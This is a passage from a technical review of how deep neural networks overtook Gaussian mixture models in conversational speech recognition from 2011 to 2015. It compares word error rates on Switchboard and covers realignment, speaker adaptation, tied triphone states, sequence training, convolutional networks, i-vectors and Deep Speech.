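Realignment contributed more, at 0.7 points on SWB and 1.0 on FSH. Maas and colleagues later found that it helped slightly more when done earlier. Realigning after two sweeps changed 16.4% of the frame labels and lowered one network's SWB word error rate from 14.7% to 14.3%. Realigning after five sweeps changed only 10% of the labels and gave a rate of 14.5%. They suggest that by then the network had begun to learn the mistakes in its original labels. Returning to the larger step size with the old labels brought no improvement,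 so the benefit came from the new labels.

### Learned and hand-designed features

Researchers had spent years designing transformations that make speech easier for Gaussian mixtures to model. Seide and colleagues added the main ones in turn to three recognisers and measured the word error rate on SWB. The networks had not yet gone through realignment.

| Technique added | Gaussian mixtures | Network, 1 layer | Network, 7 layers |
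|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| HLDA | 26.5% | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| Discriminative training | 23.6% | – | – |
| VTLN | 21.5% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Linear adaptation to the speaker | 20.4% | 21.5% | 16.4% |

HLDA reduced the errors of the mixtures by 8% but did not help either network. This is expected because HLDA multiplies every frame x by the same matrix H, and the first layer of a network already multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Since W(Hx) = (WH)x, even a shallow network can learn the combined matrix WH directly, which makes HLDA redundant.

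VTLN is different because the right amount of stretching varies from speaker to speaker. It reduced errors by 9% for the mixtures and 7% for the shallow network, but by only 2% for the deep one. Seide and colleagues had not expected this. They had applied VTLN to both networks in the same way, so they concluded that training had made the deep network largely insensitive to differences in vocal tract length. When they used stretching factors chosen by the Gaussian recogniser, the deep network did not improve.

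VTLN still helped the deep network on FSH, where it reduced the final network's error rate from 18.5% to 17.6% (5% relative), but the rate on SWB stayed at 16.1%. Some SWB speakers also appear in the training data, so the network may have handled familiar voices better than new ones. If so, the SWB results overstate how far the network replaced VTLN.

The team used linear transformations to adapt the features to each speaker. It used fMLLR with the Gaussian mixtures and a variant called feature-space discriminative linear regression (fDLR) with the networks. In fDLR, back-propagation adjusts the transformation to raise the network's probabilities for the states in a first-pass transcript. fDLR lowered the final network's error rate from 16.1% to 15.5% on SWB and from 17.6% to 16.9% on FSH, so the network was still sensitive to some differences between speakers.

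Networks could also skip some of the standard processing of the sound. Recognisers usually convert the energies in a set of frequency bands, called filter-bank features, into roughly uncorrelated numbers, because Gaussian mixtures need such inputs. In the TIMIT experiments that Hinton and colleagues review, networks did better with the unconverted filter-bank features.

Speaker adaptation was harder to replace. In 2014 Maas and colleagues measured a word error rate of 16.5% on SWB with unadapted filter-bank features and 14.9% with features adapted by fMLLR. They also tried a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at several neighbouring frequencies so that a small shift in frequency matters less. Its error rate with filter-bank features was 15.8%, which closed a little under half of the gap.

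Training on varied speech can replace some adaptation. Yu and colleagues tested a seven-layer network on read newspaper sentences with added noise and various microphones. Its average word error rate was 13.4% in a single pass, matching the best Gaussian system they knew of, which adapted to both noise and speaker. But when they trained the network only on clean speech, the average rose to 30.6%.

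### The role of tied triphone states

Seide and colleagues called the direct modelling of tied triphone states "a critical factor" in the size of the improvement. Their component tests cannot show how much it contributed, because all the networks had the same 9,304 outputs and only the use of neighbouring frames and the depth varied. Hinton and colleagues nevertheless wrote that detailed experiments on Switchboard had confirmed all three as causes of the gain. The tests do show that tied states were not enough by themselves, since the one-layer network with neighbouring frames made only 5% fewer errors than the mixtures.

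Tied states should help for three reasons. Hinton and colleagues point out that tied states put more information into each frame's label. A choice among 9,304 states can carry up to 13 bits, compared with 7 for the 120 states of 40 phones without context. The recogniser can also use its more detailed triphone models, and the network benefits from the decision tree's sensible grouping of contexts.

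The voice-search experiment did vary the outputs. Dahl and colleagues measured a gain from tied triphone states of 8.8 points with one hidden layer, from 59.3% to 68.1%, and 5.4 points with three, so the deeper network depended less on the type of output.

Later researchers made the comparison on the 300 hours of Switchboard. In *Context-Dependent Acoustic Modeling without Explicit Phone Clustering*, Raissi, Beck and colleagues (2020) used a recurrent network, which passes information from frame to frame and can draw on many more than 11 frames of an utterance. Raissi, Beck and colleagues (2021) continued the work in *Towards Consistent Hybrid HMM Acoustic Modeling*. The error rates are for the whole of Hub5'00, including CallHome.

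| Outputs | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone states without context | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| Phone states that depend on the left neighbour, without tying | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 9,001 tied triphone states | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Triphone states without tying | 13.6% | 13.5% |

Networks with plain phone states made 24% more errors than those with tied triphone states in the first paper, and 9% more in the second. The second difference may be smaller because the 2021 network was also trained to predict the neighbouring phones, although the recogniser did not use those predictions.

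If the same percentages had applied in 2011, a seven-layer network with plain phone states would have had an error rate of roughly 19% to 21% on SWB. That would still have beaten the Gaussian mixtures (23.6%), but by much less than the actual network did (17.1%). The estimate is rough and may be too favourable to plain phone states, because a recurrent network can infer a phone's context from the surrounding speech, whereas the 2011 network's input covered only about a tenth of a second. In voice search, a three-layer network with plain phone states did worse than the best Gaussian system. Tied states probably produced a substantial part of the Switchboard gain, though less than depth did.

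It is less clear that the network had to model tied states directly. Without tying, Switchboard would require about 300,000 outputs, so Raissi and colleagues split the probability into three factors:

P(left, centre, right | x) = P(left | x) × P(centre | left, x) × P(right | left, centre, x)

Here "centre" is a state of the current phone, and "left" and "right" are the neighbouring phones. This is a finer version of the split that Franco and colleagues had used in the early 1990s. With a modern network, it gave a slightly lower error rate than tied states. The earlier hybrids may therefore have been weak more because of their small, shallow networks and crude contexts than because of the split itself.

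Recognition was much faster with tied states in the 2020 tests, taking half as long as the recording, while the split model took 12 times as long as the recording. Training the split model still relied on a Gaussian system with tied states for its frame labels. *Improving Factored Hybrid HMM Acoustic Modeling without State Tying* (Raissi, Beck and colleagues, 2022) removed that dependence by training the split model from scratch, and the model outperformed a strong hybrid with tied states.

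*Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* describes other recurrent networks, which modeled phones alone. They were first trained with connectionist temporal classification, which does not need a fixed label for every frame. After further training on whole utterances, they performed as well as recurrent networks with context-dependent states.

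## The 2011 result compared with the best systems of the time

The network made 33% fewer errors than a Gaussian mixture system when both went through the audio once, did not adapt to the speaker and were trained on 309 hours of speech. Research groups' best Gaussian systems went through each call several times and adapted to each voice, and by 2004 they had about 2,000 hours of training speech. The network had a smaller advantage over these systems, or none. Its 18.5% error rate on the main test was level with that of Microsoft's own best Gaussian system, and on the whole of NIST's 2003 test it made many more errors than an IBM system from 2004.

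### How the gain depends on the baseline

When Seide and colleagues added standard techniques to both recognisers, the gap between them narrowed. The table gives both recognisers' error rates on SWB, using a seven-layer network before realignment or pruning, and the relative reductions calculated from them.

| Techniques in use | Gaussian mixtures | Network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
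| None | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
| HLDA and, for the mixtures, discriminative training | 23.6% | 17.1% | 28% |
| The same, with VTLN | 21.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| The same, with linear adaptation to the speaker | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |

Together, the techniques reduced the Gaussian mixture system's errors by 29%, but the network's by only 4%. Seide and colleagues estimate that about a third of the network's gain on FSH comes from its learned tolerance for differences in vocal tract length. A Gaussian system with vocal tract length normalization (VTLN) already has that part of the gain.

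The 20% in the last row slightly understates the network's advantage, because the network was trained on its original frame labels, while the mixtures' labels were revised on every training pass. After realignment and pruning, the adapted network had an error rate of 15.5%, which is 24% lower than the mixtures' 20.4%. On FSH, the adapted network's rate was 16.9%. Seide and colleagues don't give an FSH rate for adapted mixtures trained on 309 hours of speech. If adaptation had helped the mixtures as much as it did on SWB, their rate would have been about 23.7%, and the network's would have been 29% lower.

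The conclusion of the December 2011 paper gives a larger figure, a reduction of more than 30% relative to a Gaussian system with HLDA, discriminative training and VTLN. The published error rates do not support this. On SWB, even the final network's 16.1% is only 25% below that system's 21.5%. The claim holds for the system without VTLN, so VTLN was probably listed by mistake.

In *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (2013), Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues used open-source software to compare a deep neural network with Gaussian mixture models on the same speaker-adapted features. The network made 24% fewer errors than the mixture models on SWB, and 32% fewer than them after further training on whole utterances. This gap was at least as large as Microsoft's, which may be because the 2013 network was trained on adapted features, whereas Microsoft applied its linear adaptation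 only during recognition.

When both recognisers adapted to the speaker, the 2011 method made about a quarter fewer errors on conversational speech than the Gaussian mixture recogniser. That is still more than twice the reduction most single techniques had achieved when recognisers used Gaussian mixtures.

### The strongest Gaussian systems

The table below compares the two 2011 recognisers with stronger Gaussian systems. Rates marked "about" are plain averages of the FSH and SW halves of the 2003 test, which are roughly equal in length.

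| Recogniser | Training speech | Adapted to speaker | SWB | FSH | Whole 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mixtures | 309 hours | No | 23.6% | 27.4% | about 32.5% |
| Microsoft, network | 309 hours | No | 16.1% | 18.5% | about 23.0% |
| Microsoft, network | 309 hours | Yes | 15.5% | 16.9% | – |
| Microsoft, best mixtures | about 2,000 hours | Yes | 17.1% | 18.6% | – |
| Cambridge, mixtures, 2002 | Collections before Fisher | Yes | 16.4% | – | – |
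| IBM, mixtures, 2004, first pass | 2,100 hours | No | – | – | 28.0% |
| IBM, mixtures, 2004, full system | 2,100 hours | Yes | – | – | 16.1% |

Microsoft's best Gaussian system had 72 Gaussians per state and 102.4 million parameters. It adapted to each speaker with VTLN and MLLR and combined the transcripts of several recognisers with the ROVER voting method. Without speaker adaptation, the network beat this system by 0.1 points on FSH, or about 30 words in three hours of speech, so the two were effectively equal there. On SWB the network led by a full point. With speaker adaptation, the network made about 9% fewer errors than the Gaussian system on both tests, still with 309 hours of training speech.

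Seide and colleagues also mention error rates of around 17% to 18% for systems trained on 2,000 hours and tested on newer but similar calls. They cite the 2006 journal issue in which Stolcke and colleagues described the SRI-ICSI-UW recogniser. By comparison, Microsoft's 18.5% from a single pass looks close to the best results in the field, though at least two earlier Gaussian systems had done better.

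Cambridge's 2002 system had an error rate of 16.4% on the same SWB calls, lower than the 17.1% that Microsoft's best mixtures reached years later with far more training speech. The single-pass network's error rate was 0.3 points, or 2%, lower than Cambridge's. But Microsoft's language model was trained on transcripts of the Fisher calls, which did not exist in 2002, and in BBN's experiments using those transcripts reduced errors by about 5%. With a 2002 language model, the network would probably have been slightly worse than Cambridge's system, though that system was far slower and more elaborate.

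IBM's 2004 system was further ahead. Chen and colleagues give its error rate on the 2003 test as 16.1%, without separate figures for the test's two halves. *Confidence Score Based Speaker Adaptation of Conformer Speech Recognition Systems* (2023) describes the same test as 6.2 hours of speech from 144 speakers, divided into a Fisher half and a Switchboard half. IBM's figure therefore almost certainly includes the mobile-phone calls, on which the 2011 network had an error rate of 27.5%.

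On the whole test, IBM's Gaussian system made about 30% fewer errors than the unadapted network, nearly as large a reduction as the network had achieved over the mixtures it replaced. On the easier FSH half, IBM's error rate was probably about 14%, judging by how much better Microsoft's mixtures did on that half than on the whole test. Speaker adaptation would have closed only part of the gap. If it had helped the network as much on mobile calls as on FSH, the network's error rate on the whole test would have been about 21%.

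The 2011 network therefore set no record on the 2003 test. *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models* (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012) reported 16.4% on FSH for IBM's best Switchboard network. Kingsbury and Soltau had also worked on the 2004 system, which probably still had a slightly lower error rate on those calls.

### What the extra passes and data were worth

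IBM's full system had advantages unrelated to how it scored a frame of sound, such as repeated speaker adaptation and a final language model of 100 million word sequences. Its first pass is the closest match for Microsoft's network, since neither adapted to the speaker. On the 2003 test, the network had an error rate of about 23.0%, against 28.0% for IBM's first pass, a relative reduction of 18%, although IBM had nearly seven times as much training speech.

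This comparison is slightly uneven. IBM needed only a rough transcript from the first pass and used a model with 150,000 Gaussians for it, while the largest model in the system had 849,000. On the other hand, IBM's training speech included mobile calls, which made up half of the test.

Hinton and colleagues emphasise that the network, trained on 309 hours of speech, performed as well as a combination of Gaussian systems trained on nearly seven times as much. The older experiments with Fisher data suggest that the extra recordings helped the Gaussian systems only a little, so the result probably does not mean that the network learned as much from one hour of speech as they did from seven. Both of Microsoft's 309-hour recognisers already used the Fisher transcripts in their language model, so the 2,000-hour system had an advantage only in recordings. When BBN added the Fisher recordings to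 a system that already had the transcripts, errors fell by only 8%. At IBM, the acoustic model's share of the gain from additional data was about 7%.

Microsoft's best Gaussian system made 32% fewer errors on FSH than its single-pass Gaussian mixture system. If the additional recordings accounted for about 8%, most of the difference came from speaker adaptation, larger mixtures and the combination of several recognisers. The single-pass network matched the best Gaussian system without any of these, and its smaller training set was probably less of a disadvantage than the lack of these techniques.

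If training on several times as many recordings removes only 8% of the errors, no realistic amount of extra speech would have cut an unadapted Gaussian system's word error rate from 27.4% to the network's 18.5%, a reduction of about a third.

Google's work on voice input is a cleaner test of how much speech each method needs, because neither system adapted to the speaker. Google Voice Input transcribes spoken search queries, short messages and emails. According to Hinton and colleagues, Google's best Gaussian system, trained on a very large collection of speech, had an error rate of 16.0%. A network with four hidden layers had a rate of 12.3%, which is 23% lower. It was trained on 5,870 hours of speech, much less than the Gaussian system. However, the Gaussian system supplied the labels for the network's training frames.

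Hinton and colleagues suggest why Gaussian mixtures might need more data. A frame of speech contains dozens of numbers, but a speaker produces the sound by varying far fewer things, such as the position of the tongue and lips. The vectors for real speech should therefore lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. For points close to the surface of a sphere, a suitable model needs only the centre and the radius, while a Gaussian mixture needs a very large number of small bell curves to cover the surface. Only the few frames near each curve help to fit it, whereas every frame helps to train a network's hidden layers. The pruned network had 15.2 million weights, about a seventh of the number of parameters in Microsoft's best Gaussian system, which fits this explanation.

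The network still had an advantage when trained on more speech. Microsoft's larger 2012 network, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, had an error rate of 14.4% on SWB, 16% lower than that of the adapted Gaussian system trained on about the same amount.

Single-pass recognition was also more practical for live uses such as Seide's translation of phone calls, because a system that needs a first transcript to adapt must collect some of the caller's speech and then process it again. Networks could be slow because they use nearly all their weights on every frame, whereas IBM's recogniser computed only about a twentieth of its Gaussians per frame. Hinton and colleagues report that a network could take 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using fast processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds without loss of accuracy.

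The simpler design made low error rates available to more groups. Saon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that several groups could easily reach 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than IBM's of 2004, and they compared these figures with IBM's 15.2% in that year's evaluation. The comparison is rough because published network results in the 12% to 14% range are mostly for SWB.

### Gains on other tasks

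Switchboard was the most favourable task for deep neural networks among the five that Hinton and colleagues reviewed in 2012. The table below lists their word error rates, except for voice search, where they give sentence error rates. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Task | Network's training speech | Network | Mixtures, same data | Mixtures, more data | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
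| Switchboard, FSH | 309 hours | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% | 33% |
| Switchboard, SWB | 309 hours | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 12.3% | – | 16.0% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 30.4% | 36.2% | – | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6% | 52.3% | – | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5% | 18.8% | – | 7% |

The Switchboard reductions are relative to Gaussian mixture models trained on the same data. Relative to the adapted 2,000-hour system in the next column, they would be 6% on SWB and less than 1% on FSH.

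The two smallest gains are on the tasks for which Hinton and colleagues describe a speaker-adapted baseline. IBM's broadcast-news mixtures used VTLN, fMLLR and discriminative training of both the features and the model. Google's YouTube mixtures used fMLLR, MLLR and discriminative training. Both networks took the adapted features as input, so adaptation helped them as well as the mixtures. This pattern supports the view that part of the Switchboard gain came from comparing the network with an unadapted baseline.

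Adaptation cannot be the whole explanation, because Veselý and colleagues found a gap of 24% on Switchboard with adapted features. The networks for the other two tasks were also smaller than Microsoft's. IBM had only 50 hours of speech and used six hidden layers of 1,024 units. Google's YouTube system had 17,552 tied states, and its output layer took so much computation that the researchers limited most hidden layers to 1,000 units. Larger networks might have done better. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and six rows are too few to separate the causes.

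Google's experiments also show that the Gaussian mixtures still captured information that the networks missed. The voice-input network had an error rate of 12.2% after training on whole utterances, and combining it with the Gaussian system lowered this to 11.8%. On YouTube, the combination lowered the error rate by a further 0.9 points. Researchers in the early 1990s had seen the same effect on sentences read aloud.

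### Speakers in both the training and the test calls

Of the 40 speakers in the SWB test, 36 also appear in the training data. Seide and colleagues cite NIST's report on the 2000 evaluation for this overlap, so it had been on record for about a decade when they learned of it.

The Gaussian mixtures and the network were trained on the same calls, so the overlap between training and test speakers would make the comparison misleading only if the network benefited more from it. That is plausible, because the network fits its training data so closely.

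Seide and colleagues thought the overlap harmless because the total gain was about the same size on SWB as on FSH, which has no such overlap. The gains from individual steps were also similar. Adding neighbouring frames removed 14% of the errors on SWB and 13% on FSH, and going from one layer to seven removed 24% on both. If familiar voices had contributed much to the gain, it should have been clearly larger on SWB.

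The comparison by Veselý and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their training speech also came from Switchboard, and their network's lead over the Gaussian mixtures was almost as large on CallHome (22%) as on SWB.

Absolute error rates on SWB partly reflect the advantage of training on Switchboard, which does not carry over to other calls. *Deep Speech* (2014), which describes a later recogniser, lists results for two networks from the same earlier work, one trained on 300 hours of Switchboard and the other on 2,000 hours of Fisher. The Switchboard network had the lower error rate on SWB, 14.6% against 16.0%, despite having much less training speech. On CallHome it had the higher rate, 26.3% against 23.7%. Some of its advantage on SWB may come from familiar speakers and from similar topics, telephones and recording equipment.

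The same effect may explain why Microsoft's network beat the 2,000-hour Gaussian system by a full point on SWB but by only 0.1 on FSH, where the Fisher recordings were the better match. The improvement over matched mixtures is about the same on both tests. For a call between people the network had never heard, 18.5% is a more realistic estimate of its error rate than 16.1%.

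## From 16% to 8%, 2012 to 2015

The word error rate on the SWB half of Hub5'00 fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 8.0% in 2015. No single change accounts for most of this decline. The table shows the decline using results from Veselý and colleagues and from two IBM systems that Saon and colleagues describe. The groups used different software and language models, so the size of each drop is approximate.

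| Recogniser | What was new | WER on SWB | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2011 | Deep network | 16.1% | – |
| Veselý and colleagues, 2013 | Speaker-adapted features in training | 14.2% | 12% |
| The same | Sequence training | 12.6% | 11% |
| IBM, 2014, plain network | Speaker vectors as inputs | 11.9% | 6% |
| IBM, 2014, joint network | Convolutional layers alongside the plain ones | 10.4% | 13% |
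| IBM, 2015, old language model | 2,000 hours of speech and a recurrent layer | 9.3% | 11% |
| IBM, 2015, full system | Larger and neural language models | 8.0% | 14% |

Speaker-adapted features and sequence training lowered the error rate from 16.1% to 12.6%. Researchers had developed both techniques for Gaussian mixtures. The networks down to the 10.4% row were trained on roughly the same Switchboard recordings as Microsoft's network, so errors fell by 35% without more speech to train the acoustic model.

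### Google, IBM and public software

Google and IBM both published large-scale results at Interspeech in September 2012, a year after Microsoft's. Navdeep Jaitly, a University of Toronto student, did the work at Google, much as George Dahl had taken the method from Toronto to Microsoft. Google's network made 23% fewer errors on voice input than the company's best Gaussian system.

Few of Google's training recordings had human transcripts. A recogniser transcribed them, and Jaitly and colleagues kept those it transcribed with the highest confidence. This gave them about 5,800 hours of speech without the cost of human transcription. One training pass through all of it took 321 hours on a single graphics processor. They made six passes over a third of the data and then four over all of it, which comes to about 80 days. They called training time a significant hurdle to wide adoption.

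Maas and colleagues write that within two years deep networks had improved the recognisers of Microsoft, Google and IBM on difficult tasks. Universities could soon use the method too. In 2013 Veselý and colleagues in Brno, Edinburgh and Baltimore released their training code and scripts as part of Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit. Anyone with the Switchboard recordings could then repeat the experiment. According to *Improving Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Kaldi's first deep-network software supported pretraining with Boltzmann machines, training on graphics processors, and two kinds of sequence training. Maas and colleagues at Stanford built their baseline recogniser with Kaldi.

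### Training on whole utterances

The 2011 network was trained to label single frames, but the purpose of a recogniser is to get words right, and better frame labelling does not always help. When Maas and colleagues widened a network's input window, it labelled more frames correctly but got more words wrong. The lexicon and the language model correct many frame errors, but a few errors in the wrong place can change a word.

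Sequence training adjusts the network to improve whole transcripts. The version that Veselý and colleagues found slightly better than the others is called state-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR). It maximises

F = Σᵣ Σ_W P(W | Xᵣ) × A(W, Wᵣ)

This is the formula for minimum phone error (MPE) training of Gaussian mixtures, except that in sMBR, A counts the frames to which transcript W assigns the correct tied state, rather than the correct phones. As with the mixtures, the probability of a transcript combines the language model with an acoustic score flattened by a small exponent κ, and the sums cover only the plausible transcripts kept in the recogniser's lattice. F is therefore the average number of correct frames in those transcripts, weighted by their probability.

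Back-propagation needs an error signal for every output at every frame. For state s at frame t, the signal is

κ × γₜ(s) × (Āₜ(s) − Ā)

Here γₜ(s) is the probability that the speaker was in state s at frame t, according to the lattice. Āₜ(s) is the average accuracy of the transcripts that pass through that state at that frame, and Ā is the average over all the transcripts.

As an invented example, suppose an utterance of 100 frames has two plausible transcripts. The first has a probability of 0.6 and gets 90 frames right, and the second has a probability of 0.4 and gets 70 right, so Ā is 82. A state that occurs only in the first transcript has a signal of κ × 0.6 × (90 − 82), or 4.8κ, which pushes its output up. A state that occurs only in the second has a signal of −4.8κ. The signal is zero where both transcripts pass through the same state. Training on single frames would keep adjusting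 the network there, but sMBR adjusts it only where the transcripts pass through different states.

Researchers worked out the theory of sequence training for networks in the 1990s, and in 2009 Brian Kingsbury of IBM pointed out that networks could use the same lattice calculations as Gaussian systems. The main obstacle was computing time, since each update requires work on lattices as well as on frames.

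Kingsbury and colleagues addressed this in 2012 with Hessian-free optimisation, which takes fewer, larger steps instead of changing the weights after every small batch of frames. Many computers each calculate the slope of the objective for their share of the speech. The method also estimates how that slope is changing, which helps it choose a good direction. It was 5.5 times as fast as ordinary training with the sMBR objective. Compared with frame-by-frame training, it reduced errors by 7% to 13% on Switchboard and on noisy recordings of Levantine Arabic.

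IBM's best Switchboard network, which had reached 16.4% on the FSH calls, had an error rate of 13.3% on SWB, according to *Deep Speech*.

Veselý and colleagues compared four sequence objectives on the 300 hours of Switchboard. All systems in the table used the same speaker-adapted features, and the networks had six hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

| Acoustic model | SWB | CallHome | Whole of Hub5'00 |
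|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures with BMMI | 18.6% | 33.0% | 25.8% |
| Network, trained frame by frame | 14.2% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| The same, then MMI | 12.9% | 24.6% | 18.8% |
| The same, then BMMI | 12.9% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| The same, then MPE | 12.9% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| The same, then sMBR | 12.6% | 24.1% | 18.4% |

The choice of objective made little difference. Su, Li and colleagues (2013) at Microsoft ranked the objectives in the opposite order in *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*. MMI reduced errors by 11% to 15% on test calls similar to the training speech, more than BMMI or sMBR did.

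Part of the benefit came from better frame labels rather than the new objective, because sequence training starts with a fresh forced alignment by the network. Su and colleagues attribute 4 to 7 percentage points of their 11% to 15% reduction to further frame-by-frame training on the new labels. In a smaller experiment with 110 hours of speech, Veselý and colleagues found that new labels accounted for about half of the improvement from MMI.

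Both groups also had to stabilize the training, because a lattice contains only some of the possible transcripts. The correct one is sometimes missing, which makes the error signals for the affected frames misleadingly large. Veselý and colleagues left out these frames, which made up 2.5% of the training data. Su and colleagues either added artificial silences to the lattices or mixed the sequence objective with the frame-by-frame one.

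Results with more training speech were mixed. With 2,000 hours, Su and colleagues measured further error reductions of only 2% to 9% once the labels had been renewed. IBM's 2015 networks, trained on about the same amount, showed reductions of 12% to 17%, though these may include some benefit from better labels. At Google, MMI lowered the voice-search error rate by 0.1 points and the YouTube rate by 0.5. A recogniser had produced most of Google's training transcripts, so MMI may have helped little because it raised the scores of wrong transcripts.

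### Convolutional networks

A plain network has separate weights for every frequency band, so after learning to detect a resonance in one band, it must learn to detect it again a band higher, where a speaker with a shorter vocal tract would produce it. Convolutional networks, which researchers had used for years to recognise images, avoid this duplication.

The input is a small picture of the sound, typically 40 frequency bands by 11 frames. A convolutional unit sees only a patch of it, such as 9 bands by 9 frames, and the network applies the same weights to patches all over the picture:

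y(f, t) = g(b + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × x(f + i, t + j))

Here f is the frequency band, t the frame and g the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. A set of shared weights is called a filter. The next step, pooling, keeps only the largest value from several neighbouring bands, usually three. When a resonance moves by one band, the largest value often stays the same, so the shift does not affect the layers above.

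In *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (large-vocabulary continuous speech recognition), Sainath, Kingsbury and colleagues (2013) report that convolutional networks made 4% to 12% fewer errors than plain ones on several tasks. On 50 hours of broadcast news, they replaced plain layers with convolutional ones and kept the number of weights constant. The word error rate was 24.8% with six plain layers, 23.5% with one convolutional layer, 22.1% with two and 22.4% with three.

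An edge looks the same anywhere in a photograph, but speech patterns at low frequencies differ from those at high ones. One way to handle this is to share weights only within a narrow range of frequencies. Sainath and colleagues found it simpler to share them across all frequencies and use many more filters. Increasing the number of filters per layer from 64 to 220 lowered the error rate from 24.1% to 22.1%. Other methods from image recognition, such as overlapping pools or choosing the pooled value at random, changed the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

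Maas and colleagues tested whether these networks exploit neighbouring bands and frames. They shuffled the rows and columns of the input picture, which destroys local patterns but removes no information. The convolutional network's error rate on SWB rose from 15.8% to 17.2%, above the 16.5% of a plain network with the unshuffled input.

Older methods of speaker adaptation still helped convolutional networks. Vocal tract length normalisation lowered the IBM network's error rate on broadcast news from 21.9% to 21.3%. Feature-space MLLR (fMLLR) was harder to use because it works best on uncorrelated features, while the energies in neighbouring frequency bands are strongly correlated. Applying it directly lowered the error rate by 0.1 points. Sainath and colleagues therefore converted the energies to uncorrelated numbers, adapted those to the speaker and converted them back. This method and dropout,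 which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, together removed a further 2% to 3% of the errors with 50 hours of speech and 4% to 5% with 400 hours.

*Deep Speech* gives the SWB error rate of an IBM convolutional network from 2013 as 11.5%.

### Speaker vectors and IBM's joint network

Gaussian systems adapt to a speaker by moving all the bell curves for similar sounds in the same way. This is hard to do with a network, because its weights do not belong to particular sounds. In *Speaker adaptation of neural network acoustic models using i-vectors*, Saon, Soltau and colleagues (2013) instead used the same weights for every speaker and gave the network a description of the speaker as an additional input.

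The description, called an i-vector, comes from systems that identify people by voice. It starts from a Gaussian mixture with 2,048 curves that covers the speech of all speakers. For speaker s, the mean of each curve k shifts to

μₖ(s) = μₖ + Tₖ w(s)

The matrices Tₖ are the same for every speaker and describe the main ways voices differ. Only the i-vector, w(s), is specific to the speaker. In IBM's recogniser, the i-vector has 100 numbers. The software estimates it once for each side of a conversation and appends it to the network's input at every frame, which increases the input from 440 numbers to 540.

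Saon (2015), in the patent application *Speaker Adaptation of Neural Network Acoustic Models Using I-Vectors*, explains the benefit with an example. Some people pronounce one vowel the way most people pronounce another. An ordinary network will choose the wrong vowel for them, because most of its training examples with that sound are labeled as the other vowel. A network that also receives the i-vector can learn to raise the score of the intended vowel for these speakers and leave it unchanged for everyone else.

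On 300 hours of Switchboard, adding i-vectors to a network without speaker adaptation removed about 10% of its errors. This matched the gain from normalising vocal tract length and applying fMLLR, but needed only one recognition pass, because i-vectors can be computed without a transcript. When the features were already adapted to the speaker, i-vectors removed another 5% to 6% of the errors, so they captured something that the older methods missed.

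A convolutional network cannot easily use an i-vector because the vector's numbers have no order in time or frequency. *Joint training of convolutional and non-convolutional neural networks* (Soltau, Saon and Sainath, 2014) describes a network that handles this with two input branches. Convolutional layers process the frequency bands, while an ordinary layer processes the speaker-adapted features and the i-vector. Both branches feed into a common hidden layer, and the remaining layers are shared.

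The joint network had an error rate of 10.4% on SWB. Separately, the plain network scored 11.9% and the convolutional one 11.8%, so the gain came from combining them. Convolution alone had almost no advantage over a plain network with good information about the speaker. Averaging the scores of two separately trained networks worked nearly as well, at 10.5%, but required more computation because the two networks shared nothing. Gaussian-era groups had used the same effect when they merged the outputs of several recognisers that made different mistakes.

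### Larger networks and more speech

Some groups tried to lower error rates with larger networks. Maas and colleagues trained plain networks with up to 400 million weights, about ten times the usual number. With 300 hours of training speech, going beyond 100 million weights brought no benefit. On a sample of the training speech, the error rate kept falling, from 17.5% with 36 million weights to 11.6% with 200 million, but on SWB it stayed close to 15%. The larger networks were overfitting the training speech. Dropout lowered the error rate by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

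With 2,100 hours of training data, larger networks did help, but by less each time. Going from 36 million weights to 200 million lowered the error rate on SWB from 16.2% to 15.3%, and doubling the size again lowered it only to 15.0%. Raising momentum, the share of previous updates carried into the next one, lowered the error rate more than this elevenfold increase in size. Most earlier work had set momentum to 0.90, and raising it to 0.99 in an otherwise identical network lowered the rate from 18.3% to 16.3%.

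The best network trained on 2,100 hours had an error rate of 19.1% on the whole of Hub5'00, and the best one trained on 300 hours had 20.2%. Using seven times as much speech and four times as many weights therefore reduced errors by about 5%. Veselý and colleagues had already reached 18.4% with 300 hours and a much smaller network, probably because they used sequence training. Maas and colleagues used only frame-by-frame training so that they could study size separately.

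*Deep Speech*, by Awni Hannun and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, describes a more radical recogniser, with no hidden Markov models, tied states or pronunciation lexicon. At every time step, a neural network computes from the audio the probability of each letter, a space, an apostrophe or a "blank". The network has five hidden layers, one of which is recurrent and passes information along the utterance in both directions.

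Such a network needs no forced alignment, because connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which the letters could line up with the sound:

P(c | x) = Σ_π Πₜ P(πₜ | x)

Here c is the correct string of letters, and π runs over every step-by-step sequence that becomes c after merging repeated symbols and removing blanks. For example, "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both become "cat".

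The network's spelling is often phonetic ("bostin" for "boston"), so the system still needs a language model to choose among candidate transcripts. It looks for the string with the highest value of

log P(c | x) + α × log P_LM(c) + β × (number of words in c)

where P_LM is the language model's probability and the researchers tune α and β on held-out speech.

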